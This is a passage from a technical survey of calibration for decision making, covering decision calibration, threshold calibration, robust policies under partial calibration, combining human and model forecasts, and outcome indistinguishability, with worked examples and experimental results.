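Classwise calibration corresponds to users who care about a single class, such as melanoma. They can assert that the lesion is a melanoma, deny it, or abstain, and each user sets the losses for a false assertion and a false denial. Full calibration corresponds to all loss functions. The proof uses a user who reports the whole list of probabilities and incurs the log score. This user takes a different action for each list, so the real and simulated losses can match for every loss function only if each list is correct. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) adds that a predictor close to full calibration is also close to decision calibration if the losses are bounded.

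Few real decisions fit the narrower classes. The classifier of cats, dogs, cars and ships satisfies two standard definitions of calibration, confidence and classwise, but swaps the probabilities of an animal between two kinds of image. A cost-threshold user who loses 0.6 by acting, and 1 by failing to act on an animal, acts only on the images where the predicted probability of an animal is 0.7. This user expects an average loss of 0.55 but incurs 0.65, and has reason for regret because acting on every image, or on none, would have reduced the loss to 0.6.

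### Limiting the number of actions

Zhao and colleagues protect users like this one without requiring full calibration by including every possible loss function but limiting the number of actions to $K$. A clinic has only a few options, such as treating, waiting and ordering a biopsy. They also allow the simulated and real losses to differ by up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ times the size of the loss function. This size is the square root of the sum of an action's squared losses over all outcomes, computed for the action that makes it largest.

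A three-class example shows why this makes checking easier. The possible lists of probabilities form a triangle with a corner for each class. An action's expected loss is a weighted sum of the three probabilities, so the lists for which two actions are equally good lie on a straight line. A user with $K$ actions therefore divides the triangle into at most $K$ straight-edged pieces and takes the same action throughout each. With more classes, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional simplex and the edges become flat boundaries.

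Let $R_a$ be the region in which the user takes action $a$, let $\ell_a$ be the list of that action's losses for each class, and write the outcome $y$ as a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The simulated loss minus the real loss is

$$\sum_{a} \Big\langle \ell_a,\; \mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)\,\mathbf{1}(p\in R_a)\big] \Big\rangle .$$

The second part of each term is the predictor's average error in the region, weighted by how often predictions fall there. For given regions, the most damaging loss function of size 1 puts each $\ell_a$ in the same direction as this error, so that the term equals the error's length. The definition then reduces to the condition that, for every way of dividing the simplex into $K$ regions with flat boundaries,

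$$\sum_{a} \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)\,\mathbf{1}(p\in R_a)\big] \Big\| \le \varepsilon .$$

This condition doesn't involve a loss function, so one only has to search over divisions. In the cat and dog example, a flat boundary separates the two kinds of image. The errors on the two sides are about 0.14 each and add up to about 0.28, so the predictor fails for any tolerance below that.

There are infinitely many possible divisions, but flat boundaries can split a finite sample in relatively few ways, so one sample can give reasonably accurate error estimates for all of them. Zhao and colleagues prove that with $N$ labelled examples and $m$ classes, the estimated error for every division is within about $K^{3/2}m/\sqrt{N}$ of its true value, leaving out constants and logarithms. By this bound, doubling the number of classes requires about four times as many examples for the same accuracy.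 For the earlier predictor with 50 pairs of classes, the number of examples needed to check full calibration doubled with every four classes added.

That predictor also shows what kind of error the new definition tolerates. It used $2^{50}$ equally likely lists, and in one version each list had a single fixed class, drawn at random from that list's probabilities. This made the predictor far from fully calibrated. But a region with flat boundaries that covers a noticeable share of cases contains so many lists that the errors from these random draws almost certainly cancel. A user with few actions can therefore trust the predictions, although someone with a separate action for each list could exploit the errors.

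The saving depends on the tolerance. With $\varepsilon = 0$, even two actions would require full calibration, because if errors cancel on both sides of every flat boundary, they must be zero for each list. This follows from the Cramér–Wold theorem, which for yes-or-no events reduces to the earlier argument about neighbouring cut-offs. Two-action users can therefore expose C through their wrong loss estimates.

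For one chosen loss, a user can also derive a simpler predictor that is fully calibrated up to the same tolerance. A clinic that either treats a lesion or leaves it can replace every list that leads to treatment with the average of those lists, and do the same with the lists that lead to no treatment. Only two lists remain, and the condition on regions ensures that each is close to the observed frequencies. The clinic's actions stay the same, because an action that is the best response to each of several lists is also the best response to their average. Merging the lists removes distinctions that other clinics may need, so the company should still distribute the original predictor and let each clinic derive its own version.

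### Repairing a predictor

Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm for correcting an existing predictor with labelled examples. It adapts earlier work on multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within many overlapping groups, and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the division into $K$ regions with the largest total error. Stop if this error is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. In each region, calculate the average difference between the outcomes and the predictions.
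3. Add this difference to every prediction in the region, and adjust any result that is no longer a valid list of probabilities.

For C, the algorithm separates the forecasts of 0.4 from those of 0.6 and finds that the first are 0.2 too high and the second 0.2 too low. One correction turns C into B and lowers the squared error from 0.20 to 0.16. The algorithm moves all the forecasts in a region by the same amount, so it usually preserves the differences between them.

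The process ends because each round lowers the average squared error, which cannot fall below 0. If a region contains a share $w_a$ of the cases and its predictions move by $d_a$, the average squared error falls by $w_a\|d_a\|^2$. Until the algorithm stops, the sum of $w_a\|d_a\|$ over the regions exceeds $\varepsilon$, and Zhao and colleagues deduce that each round lowers the squared error by at least $\varepsilon^2/K$. The squared error is never above 2, so the number of rounds is at most of order $K/\varepsilon^2$. With three actions and a tolerance of 0.1, there are no more than 600 rounds. This limit is loose because the shares $w_a$ add up to 1, which implies that each round lowers the error by at least $\varepsilon^2$.

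The first step, finding a bad division, is the hard one. Gopalan and colleagues show that, even with two actions, it is as hard as a well-known learning problem, finding a flat boundary that separates two kinds of points about as well as possible when no boundary separates them perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the number of classes. So although decision calibration needs only a manageable amount of data, it may take too much computation to be practical.

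Zhao and colleagues get around this in practice by softening the boundaries. They imagine a user who takes each action with a probability that changes smoothly with the prediction, instead of always taking the best action. They can then search for the worst division by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Sharp boundaries are limiting cases of soft ones, so a predictor that satisfies the condition for all soft divisions also satisfies it for all sharp ones. But gradient descent may fail to find the worst division, and Gopalan and colleagues point out that there is no proof that the method is correct or fast. They propose a weaker definition, projected smooth calibration, which covers questions such as whether an image shows any kind of animal. It also replaces sharp cut-offs with gradual ones, and a computer can check it in polynomial time for a fixed tolerance.

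A second problem with the soft version is that its regions overlap, so the correction requires inverting a matrix that describes the overlaps. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, note that estimating this inverse can take arbitrarily many examples when the matrix is nearly singular. They stabilise the calculation by adding a small term to the matrix. Their algorithm needs a number of examples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^6$ for a repaired version of the original, and their method also covers many losses that are not linear in the outcome. They treat the soft rule as a description of real people, who usually but not always choose the best action.

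### Results on skin lesions and photographs

The main experiment used HAM10000, a public collection of images of seven types of skin lesion. Zhao and colleagues trained the image classifier DenseNet-121 to about 90% accuracy. They used about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, with losses based on medical knowledge, the actual loss was generally much greater than the loss it would have expected from the classifier. After recalibration, the actual and expected losses almost matched.

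They then drew 500 random loss functions with three actions, taking each entry from a normal distribution, and measured the gap between simulated and real loss. They compared their method with two standard ones. Temperature scaling makes all the predictions more or less confident by rescaling the network's raw scores with a single number, and Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible transformation of the whole list of scores. The new method started from the temperature-scaled predictions and converged in about five rounds, far fewer than the theoretical upper bound. It reduced both the average and the largest gap across the 500 losses more than Dirichlet calibration did. Accuracy rose by 0.40% and the squared error fell by 0.010. Results with two and five actions were similar, although with five the method began to overfit the recalibration data sooner.

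The second experiment used photographs from ImageNet, with between 10 and 1,000 classes and existing classifiers such as Inception-v3. It used 40,000 labelled images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. With 1,000 classes, the method still reduced the gap, but the reduction was smaller, took more rounds and came with more overfitting. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 classes but became much worse as the number of classes grew. On average, the new method increased accuracy by 0.30% and reduced squared error by 0.0017.

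These results are stronger evidence that decision calibration makes loss estimates accurate than that it improves decisions. On the skin lesions, the average loss fell only slightly. The experiments tested only whether users could estimate the loss of their own best response, not the loss of other users' decision rules. They used 500 random losses, which is a small sample from a class that contains every loss with three actions. A random loss is as likely to penalise treating a cancer as leaving it untreated, so the averages may not reflect the losses clinics would face.

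A general correction can improve decisions more than one designed around them. Preciado (2026) simulated a controller that uses forecasts to plan its next moves in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*. Correcting the errors relevant to the controller's chosen plans lowered the expected cost by 2.6%. A general correction of equal complexity, based on the situation in which each forecast was made, lowered it by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions.

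### The uninformative forecaster

Forecaster A satisfies decision calibration. It always predicts the overall frequencies, so every case falls in the same region however we divide the simplex, and the average error there is zero. A clinic that receives the same seven probabilities for every patient can calculate its average loss exactly. It also has no regret, because every rule based on these predictions treats all patients alike.

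Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their algorithm does more than satisfy the definition. They guarantee that, with enough data, recalibration raises the squared error by no more than a small tolerance. The company therefore can't meet the definition by replacing a good classifier such as C with A, because that would raise the squared error.

This protection is only as good as the original predictor, because the algorithm can't add information that the classifier never had. If the company starts with A, the algorithm finds nothing to correct and returns A. The guarantee about squared error is also weak for predictors that are informative but badly miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of rain as 0 on half the days and 1 on the other half, and it rains on 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. The forecaster's squared error is 0.30. Replacing every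 forecast with 0.5 would lower the error to 0.25 but destroy all the information. The algorithm would instead move the forecasts to 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the error to 0.21 and keeps the two groups distinct. Its corrections therefore preserve information better than the guarantee requires.

### A promise about averages

The company's promise to a clinic concerns the clinic's total across patients, so the clinic can't make the same promise to an individual patient. Suppose the classifier gives a group of patients a 50% chance of melanoma, when the true chance is 40% for the younger half and 60% for the older half. The errors cancel in the clinic's total, but the prediction is wrong for every patient. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading the definition as a guarantee about individual decisions. The definition also covers only decision rules that depend on the prediction alone, so the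 promise doesn't apply to a clinic that also considers a patient's age.

Even the average can be wrong if the mix of patients changes. A clinic that sees only the older half would find melanoma in 60% of these cases instead of 50%. Preciado studies this problem for controllers whose forecasts were reliable on average in one mix of situations, and calculates which additional averages to check to cover a stated range of other mixes. In a constructed example with 240 situations, covering the whole range took three additional checks, and two were enough to remove at least 80.8% of the largest possible error. The method assumes that the chances of each outcome within a situation stay the same. In a more encouraging test, reported in the published version of the 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues recalibrated classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on distorted ones. Recalibration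 still improved both the losses and the loss estimates, though the theory doesn't guarantee this.

Even a cautious user can sensibly trust the predictions within the population the guarantee covers. Preciado cites a result by Kiyani and colleagues on when the action that would be best if the predictions were correct also protects best against the worst outcome frequencies that a partial guarantee allows.

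### Threshold calibration for numerical outcomes

Many forecasts predict a number instead of a class. A hospital may want to know how long its current patients will stay, so that it can schedule a new patient when a bed is likely to become free within three days. In 2021, *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, by Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, adapted the promise of accurate loss estimation to users like this hospital. These users choose between two actions, and their loss depends only on the action and on whether the outcome is above or below a cut-off.

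The forecast for a patient is a cumulative distribution $F$, which gives the probability $F(t)$ of a stay of at most $t$ days. The best response is to act when $F(t_0)$, the probability of a stay below the user's cut-off $t_0$, is high enough (or low enough, depending on the costs). A forecaster satisfies threshold calibration if

$$\Pr\big[F(y)\le c \;\big|\; F(t_0)\le \alpha\big] = c \quad\text{for all } t_0,\ \alpha \text{ and } c.$$

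The forecasts must satisfy probabilistic calibration separately among patients whose predicted chance of leaving by day $t_0$ is at most $\alpha$ and among the remaining patients. In each group, 10% of patients must leave by the 10% point of their forecast, 20% by the 20% point, and so on. Forecasters commonly run this test on all cases together. Splitting the cases by whether the user acts keeps errors in the two groups from cancelling, and lets the hospital predict how often it will wrongly schedule a patient or wrongly leave a bed empty.

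The repair algorithm resembles the one for classes. It finds the cut-off and probability with the largest error, splits the cases accordingly, recalibrates each group, and repeats for at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Sahoo and colleagues tested it on hospital stays from the MIMIC-III medical database and on several other datasets. Threshold calibration reduced the gap between predicted and real loss the most, while ordinary probabilistic calibration did not reduce it consistently. When the forecasts came from a flexible family of distributions, a method that aimed for full calibration increased both the gap and the loss. The researchers suspect this happened because the recalibration data contained too few cases with similar forecasts.

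Sahoo and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives every patient the overall distribution of lengths of stay satisfies their definition too. They also assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption could fail if a hospital discharged patients early because it had promised their beds to someone else.

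## Users who are cautious or know more than the forecaster

A clinic may have to use a classifier whose guarantee is weaker than decision calibration. For example, its probabilities may only be guaranteed to be right on average. The clinic then has to decide how much to trust each probability. Its doctors may also have learned things from examining the patient that a photograph can't show, and they need a way to combine that knowledge with the classifier's probabilities.

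### Calibration against a set of tests

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study a user who knows which calibration tests a forecaster passes but nothing else about how outcomes relate to the forecasts. A test is a function $h$ that assigns a weight to each forecast. The forecaster passes a set of tests $\mathcal{H}$ if the weighted errors average to zero for each of them:

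$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(p)\,(y-p)\big]=0 \quad\text{for all } h\in\mathcal{H}.$$

If $h$ is 1 for every forecast, the test checks only that the forecasts are right on average. If $h$ is 1 for forecasts between 0.2 and 0.3 and 0 for all others, it checks the average error within that range. Forecasts that pass the test for every possible $h$ are fully calibrated.

Let $q(p)$ be the true frequency of the event among cases with forecast $p$. The user doesn't know $q$, but the tests narrow it down to the set

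$$\mathcal{Q}=\big\{q:\ \mathbb{E}[h(p)\,(q(p)-p)]=0 \ \text{ for all } h\in\mathcal{H}\big\}.$$

This set always includes $q(p)=p$, the case in which every forecast is correct. A cautious user chooses the policy, meaning a rule from forecasts to actions, that has the lowest expected loss in the worst case:

$$\min_{a(\cdot)}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a(p),q(p))\big],$$

where $\ell(a,q)$ is the expected loss of action $a$ when the event has probability $q$. Under full calibration, only $q(p)=p$ remains and this minimax policy is the best response. With no tests at all, the forecasts could mean anything, so the user ignores them and picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest.

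### When trusting the forecast is the cautious choice

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a user no longer needs to be cautious once the forecaster passes a particular set of tests, one per action. Each action has a region of forecasts to which it is the best response, and its test equals 1 inside that region and 0 outside. When the forecaster passes all of these tests, the best response is minimax optimal, and adding further tests never changes that. The condition is slightly stronger than decision calibration for a single user, because the average forecast in each region must match the true frequency, not just produce the right loss.

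The general proof uses the same reasoning as this example. Forecaster G gives rain probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, and the user carries an umbrella at 0.5 or above and loses 1 for each mistake. If G passes this user's two tests, it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast below 0.5 and on 70% of the others. A user who trusts G therefore has an average loss of 0.3, whatever the frequency of rain for each separate forecast. No other policy can guarantee a lower average loss, because G's forecasts might all be correct, and in that case the best response to them has the lowest average loss by definition.

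In general, the tests determine the trusting user's loss because the user takes the same action throughout each region, and that action's expected loss is linear in the frequency. A user who follows any other policy could be in the world where the forecasts are correct. Adding tests shrinks $\mathcal{Q}$ but never removes that world, so the argument still holds.

The result differs from having no swap regret. Suppose that it rains on 60% of the days when G forecasts 0.2, none of the days when it forecasts 0.4, all of the days when it forecasts 0.6 and 40% of the days when it forecasts 0.8. G still passes both tests. Someone who carried the umbrella only at 0.2 and 0.6 would have a loss of 0.2, compared with the trusting user's 0.3. Swap regret doesn't include this improvement, because a swap rule has to treat the 0.2 and 0.4 days alike. The minimax comparison includes this policy, but the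 policy does worse there because its loss would be 0.6 if G's forecasts were correct.

The theorem compares the best response with every policy based on the forecast, but it doesn't rule out a better one. It is also easier to satisfy than it looks, since the proof needs only a correct estimate of the trusting user's loss. If the umbrella user knew only that forecaster F's loss estimate was correct, trusting F would be minimax optimal, even though this user would do better to carry the umbrella every day. The region tests reject F, whose lower forecast is far below the true frequency, but forecaster A passes every test and guarantees this user a loss of 0.5.

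A company can combine the tests of many clinics, and trusting the predictions is then minimax optimal for each clinic. Kiyani and colleagues show that if the forecaster passes the tests only up to an error $\varepsilon$, trusting the predictions is still nearly minimax optimal, and the shortfall is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the number of actions.

### Responding to the average of a bin

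Practitioners often recalibrate a model by sorting its forecasts into bins and correcting the average in each one. If the bins don't match the regions in which a user takes different actions, trusting each forecast may no longer be the safest policy. Suppose that G's forecasts are known only to be right on average below 0.5 and above it. A cost-threshold user with $c=0.35$ who trusts G acts at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and has a loss of 0.3125 if all the forecasts are correct. But the averages would also be right if it rained on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.2 and never at 0.4, which would raise the loss to 0.4125.

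The cautious user should respond to the bin's mean instead, because in the worst case every forecast in a bin has the same true frequency, and the differences between forecasts carry no information. The mean of the lower bin is 0.3, so this user doesn't act on any day in that bin. The user acts on every day in the upper bin and has a loss of exactly 0.325 in every world consistent with the guarantee. With only one bin, the cautious user responds to the overall frequency every day, as if the forecaster were A.

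For other finite sets of tests, the user works out a worst-case frequency for each forecast and responds to that. Let $L(r)$ be the lowest expected loss available when the event has probability $r$. The worst-case frequency for forecast $p$ is

$$q^*(p)\in\arg\max_{r}\Big\{L(r)-r\sum_i\lambda_i h_i(p)\Big\}.$$

The first term favours frequencies at which even the best action has a high loss. The numbers $\lambda_i$, which come from a convex optimisation problem, keep the frequencies consistent with the tests.

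### Renting bicycles and buying houses

If a model has a linear last layer and is trained to minimise squared error, then at the optimum its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, so it passes the test $h(p)=p$ without any extra calibration step. Kiyani and colleagues used this test to derive a robust policy for two public datasets.

In the first dataset, the model predicts a city's daily number of bicycle rentals from the weather and the calendar, and the user chooses a staffing level of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. In the second, it predicts house values in California, and the user chooses an investment level of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. The payoff is 0.9 times the chosen level times the outcome, minus a cost that rises with the level. The costs in the housing example make the highest level a poor choice even for the most valuable house, so that user has only two reasonable options.

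The researchers compared the policies on ordinary test data and on outcomes altered to hurt one policy or the other while still passing the test.

| Outcomes | Bicycles, trusting | Bicycles, robust | Housing, trusting | Housing, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst for the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst for the trusting policy | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

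Caution lowers the payoff by about 2% for bicycles and 4% for housing when nothing unusual happens, and raises it by about 5% and 7% when the outcomes are as bad as possible for someone who trusts the model. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how often real outcomes shift in such a damaging way, which we can't learn from these constructed outcomes.

### Knowledge the forecaster lacks

The minimax theorem and the older results on calibration consider only policies based on the forecast alone. Jessica Hullman objects that this restriction makes the claim that calibration is enough for good decisions nearly a tautology. The restriction also fits poorly with the reasons for keeping experts involved. If a doctor knew nothing beyond the prediction, the hospital could automate the decision. Hospitals keep doctors partly because they may notice something missing from the model's data or recognise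 that its assumptions no longer hold. Hullman expects that many organisations check a medical model's calibration before deployment and only sporadically afterwards.

Her other objection concerns accountability. A doctor may have to show that a particular decision was not negligent, given the information available. Many predictors can be calibrated on the same patients yet give the same person different probabilities, so calibration doesn't determine what the doctor should have believed about that patient.

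*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst case for an expert who defers to a calibrated model. The model's features are uninformative, while the expert's private information reveals the outcome exactly. If half the patients have the disease, the model gives everyone a probability of 0.5, and a doctor who relies on that number is wrong half the time, even though the doctor's own information would have given the right answer in every case.

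Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tested whether emergency room doctors had information that a standard risk score lacked. They studied 2,893 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors either admitted to hospital or sent home. The score uses nine facts about each patient. At most levels of the score, patients who were admitted were more likely to suffer an adverse event than patients with the same score who were sent home. The doctors therefore knew something that the score left out, even though the score was about as good as they were overall. The analysis assumes that admission itself didn't change the outcome.

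The researchers then grouped patients whom no simple decision tree could usefully tell apart, which reduced more than 5,000 combinations of characteristics to seven groups. A hospital can check in which groups the doctors' judgment adds information, and ask for that judgment only for patients in those groups.

### Two calibrated opinions can mislead

If the doctor and the model are both calibrated, it seems natural to average their probabilities or to follow whichever is more confident. The following 20 patients show how this can fail:

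| Patients | Model | Doctor | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

The model and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. For example, 12 of the 15 patients the model gives a probability of 0.8 have the disease. Treating everyone whose probability exceeds 0.5 leads to five mistakes, whether the probabilities come from the model or the doctor. Averaging the two probabilities, or following whichever is further from 0.5, means treating all six patients on whom the model and the doctor disagree, which leads to eight mistakes.

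Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for combining a person's and a model's predictions will, in some setting, make more mistakes than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. A rule can still safely follow either party when that party is completely certain. If a calibrated doctor gives a probability of 1, every such patient has the disease, whatever the model predicts. This doesn't hold at 0.95, because the 5% of patients without the disease may be exactly those on whom the model disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party could decide while the other overrides only obvious errors.

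Minimax reasoning leads to the same cautious advice in this example. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) analyzes the payoff that a user with several calibrated experts can guarantee against every sequence of outcomes consistent with the experts' calibration. For the 20 patients, the best guarantee is at most five mistakes, which the user gets by always following the same party.

Yet someone who knew how the two sets of predictions relate to the outcomes could get every case right by treating patients only when the model and the doctor agree. Knowing that the predictions are calibrated isn't enough to find this rule. One has to learn it from records that contain both predictions and the outcome, as Alur and colleagues do, or rely on an assumption such as independence.

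### Aligning a model's confidence with the user's

Even with such records, few doctors would adopt a rule of treating patients when both probabilities are low. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational user's policy is monotone, meaning that a rise in either probability never makes the user less willing to treat. Among the 20 patients, the best monotone policy is to treat only when both probabilities are 0.8, which leaves two sick patients untreated. The perfect policy isn't monotone, because among the patients to whom the model gives 0.4, the sick ones are exactly those the doctor is doubtful about.

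Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many settings like this, in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is a sensible guide on average, but every monotone policy is suboptimal. This can happen even if the model gives the exact probability of the outcome for the features it sees.

Their remedy is to align the model's confidence $b$ with the user's prior confidence $h$. The alignment error is

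$$\max_{h\le h',\; b\le b'}\ \Pr(y=1\mid h,b)-\Pr(y=1\mid h',b').$$

If it is zero or below, the event never becomes less likely when neither confidence falls, and some monotone policy is optimal. Under a slightly more tolerant version of the definition, if the error is at most $\alpha$, some monotone policy is within $2.5\alpha$ of the optimum for a user who loses 1 for each mistake. In the table, the error is 1, the largest possible.

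A model can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which means being calibrated separately at each level of the user's confidence. When the doctor gives a patient 0.8, the model's 0.8 becomes 1 and its 0.4 becomes 0. When the doctor gives a patient 0.4, the model's 0.8 becomes 0 and its 0.4 becomes 1. The doctor can then simply follow the model.

The doctor must state a confidence before seeing the prediction, and the model then combines that confidence with the patient's features. The model uses nothing else from the doctor, so it gives the same prediction for two patients with different symptoms if they have the same features and the doctor is equally sure about both.

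Jessica Hullman doubts that multicalibration is realistic where there are many possible diagnoses or the data are hard to divide into groups, and notes that some medical researchers consider its most demanding form utopian. Multicalibrating over a handful of confidence levels is much easier, because the groups don't overlap and the data needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

Systems that receive only the doctor's answer, without a confidence, have a harder task. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the best way of combining a model's probabilities with a single human answer generally loses some of the human's information. For example, a diagnosis of melanoma looks the same whether the doctor was 55% or 95% sure. Other systems decide for each case whether the doctor or the model should make the prediction.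 To do that well, the system must identify the cases where each is better, which is impossible if the doctor relies on information the system can't observe.

### Experiments with people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for misalignment in existing data from four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes from census data. The data contained 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who stated their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's confidence. People raised their confidence more when the classifier's was higher, as the assumption of monotone policies implies. The classifier's advice improved their predictions in every task, but they outperformed the classifier only at recognising cities, where confidence was almost perfectly aligned. There were only four tasks, so other differences between the tasks could explain this pattern.

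Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. The player then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. For each probability it gave, one pile had more red cards than that probability implied, and another had fewer by the same number.

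Three groups of about 100 players used the same AI but saw different selections of cards. In the poorly aligned group, the selection made red look more likely when a pile had fewer red cards than the AI's probability implied, and less likely when it had more. A second group saw cards with the opposite bias, and a third saw an unbiased selection. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the poorly aligned group, compared with 0.10 and 0.06 in the others. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group.

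This comparison doesn't isolate the AI's contribution, because the groups also differed in how misleading their own cards were. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards were selected in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated its AI using the stated confidence of 302 other people. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players ended with the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

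The theory also explains little of the difference between the first three groups. The best monotone policy was about equally accurate in all three, while the accuracy of the players' final guesses varied more. Misalignment may have made the AI's advice harder to use, but it barely lowered the accuracy a rational player could achieve.

Other studies cast doubt on whether calibrating probabilities helps the people who use them. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one in which people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was deliberately skewed, and another in which showing confidence helped whether or not it was calibrated.

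*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) examines what people learn from such displays in a preregistered experiment. The 300 participants, all novices, judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practised with feedback, then saw the predictions of a classifier with 94% accuracy, and then judged new images alone. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

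Only the group with the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The miscalibration part of their squared error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while it hardly changed in the other groups. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The novices had started out far too certain, giving probabilities of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9 almost half the time. A calibrated classifier that is right 94% of the time must also give probabilities near 0 or 1 for most images, so the novices saw few intermediate probabilities to learn from.

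## Outcome indistinguishability: testing a predictor against real outcomes

Decision calibration covers only decision rules that depend on the prediction alone, so its guarantees don't apply to a clinic that also considers a patient's age. Outcome indistinguishability allows tests that use the patient's whole file. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives old patient files. The outcome in each file is either what really happened or a random draw from the program's stated probability. The program passes if the board can't distinguish the two cases.

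This approach doesn't require defining an individual patient's true probability of survival. If the program used only a few facts about each patient, many patients would have identical records, and a prediction of 70% could mean that 70% of them survive. But if the program uses their genomes, every record may be unique. Each patient has only one outcome, which may have been certain from the start. The board can still check whether the outcomes look as if they came from the program's probabilities.

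### The definition and four levels of access

Let $x$ be a patient's file and $p(x)$ the predicted probability of survival. The real outcome $y$ is 1 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, and the simulated outcome $\tilde y$ is 1 with probability $p(x)$. A test, or distinguisher, is a procedure $A$ that examines a file with an outcome and either accepts it (output 1) or rejects it (output 0). The program is outcome indistinguishable for a collection $\mathcal{A}$ of tests, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

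$$\Big|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } A\in\mathcal{A}.$$

A program can fail a test because the test accepts its simulated files too often. Suppose a test accepts exactly the files of patients who survived, and 70% of the real patients survived. A program whose simulated patients survive 90% of the time fails, because the two acceptance rates differ by 0.2.

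Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels according to what else the board can see. Each level allows every test from the levels before it.

| Level | What the board sees besides the file and outcome |
|---|---|
| No access | Nothing |
| Sample access | The program's prediction for this patient |
| Oracle access | The program's predictions for any patients the board chooses |
| Code access | The program's full code |

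### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The first two levels closely match two definitions from research on fairness. To see why, let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of survival, which may be 0 or 1. A test accepts a real file with probability $p^*(x)A(x,1)+(1-p^*(x))A(x,0)$, and a simulated file with the same probability except that $p$ replaces $p^*$. The difference between the two acceptance rates is therefore

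$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(x)-p(x))\,(A(x,1)-A(x,0))\big].$$

The second factor is 1 for patients whose files the test accepts only if they survived, $-1$ for patients whose files it accepts only if they died, and 0 for everyone else. A test without access to the predictions can therefore only compare the program's errors in two groups of patients. If the predictions are right on average in every such group, the program passes. If they are wrong on average in some group, a test that accepts only survivors from that group will detect the error. Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average within every group in a given collection.

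With sample access, a test can also select patients by their predictions, such as women over 60 with a predicted survival chance of 0.7. By the same argument, the predictor must be multicalibrated, meaning that 70% of these women survive, and likewise for every other group and prediction.

A program can pass at the first level and fail at the second. Suppose that every patient has a true survival chance of 1/2, but the program assigns each one a prediction of 0 or 1 at random. In any large group that a simple test can pick out, the predictions average about 1/2, so the program passes at the first level. A board that sees the predictions can use a test that accepts survivors whose prediction was 1. This test accepts a quarter of the real files and half of the simulated ones.

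Both levels protect small groups poorly unless the tolerance is very small. An average error of $e$ in a group with a share $w$ of the patients changes the acceptance rate by only $w \times e$. With a tolerance of 0.01, the predictions for a group with 1% of the patients can be completely wrong. Dwork and colleagues therefore reduce the tolerance in proportion to the size of the smallest group they want to protect.

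### When an uninformative forecaster passes

Whether forecaster A passes depends on whether a test can distinguish B's two groups of days. Suppose a test accepts a day if it belongs to the drier group and it rained. Half of all days are in that group and it rains on a fifth of them, so the test accepts 10% of real days. With outcomes simulated from A's constant forecast of 0.5, it accepts 25%, so A fails for any tolerance below 0.15. With outcomes simulated from B's forecasts, it accepts 10%, so B passes. A also passes if no test can identify a day's group better than chance.

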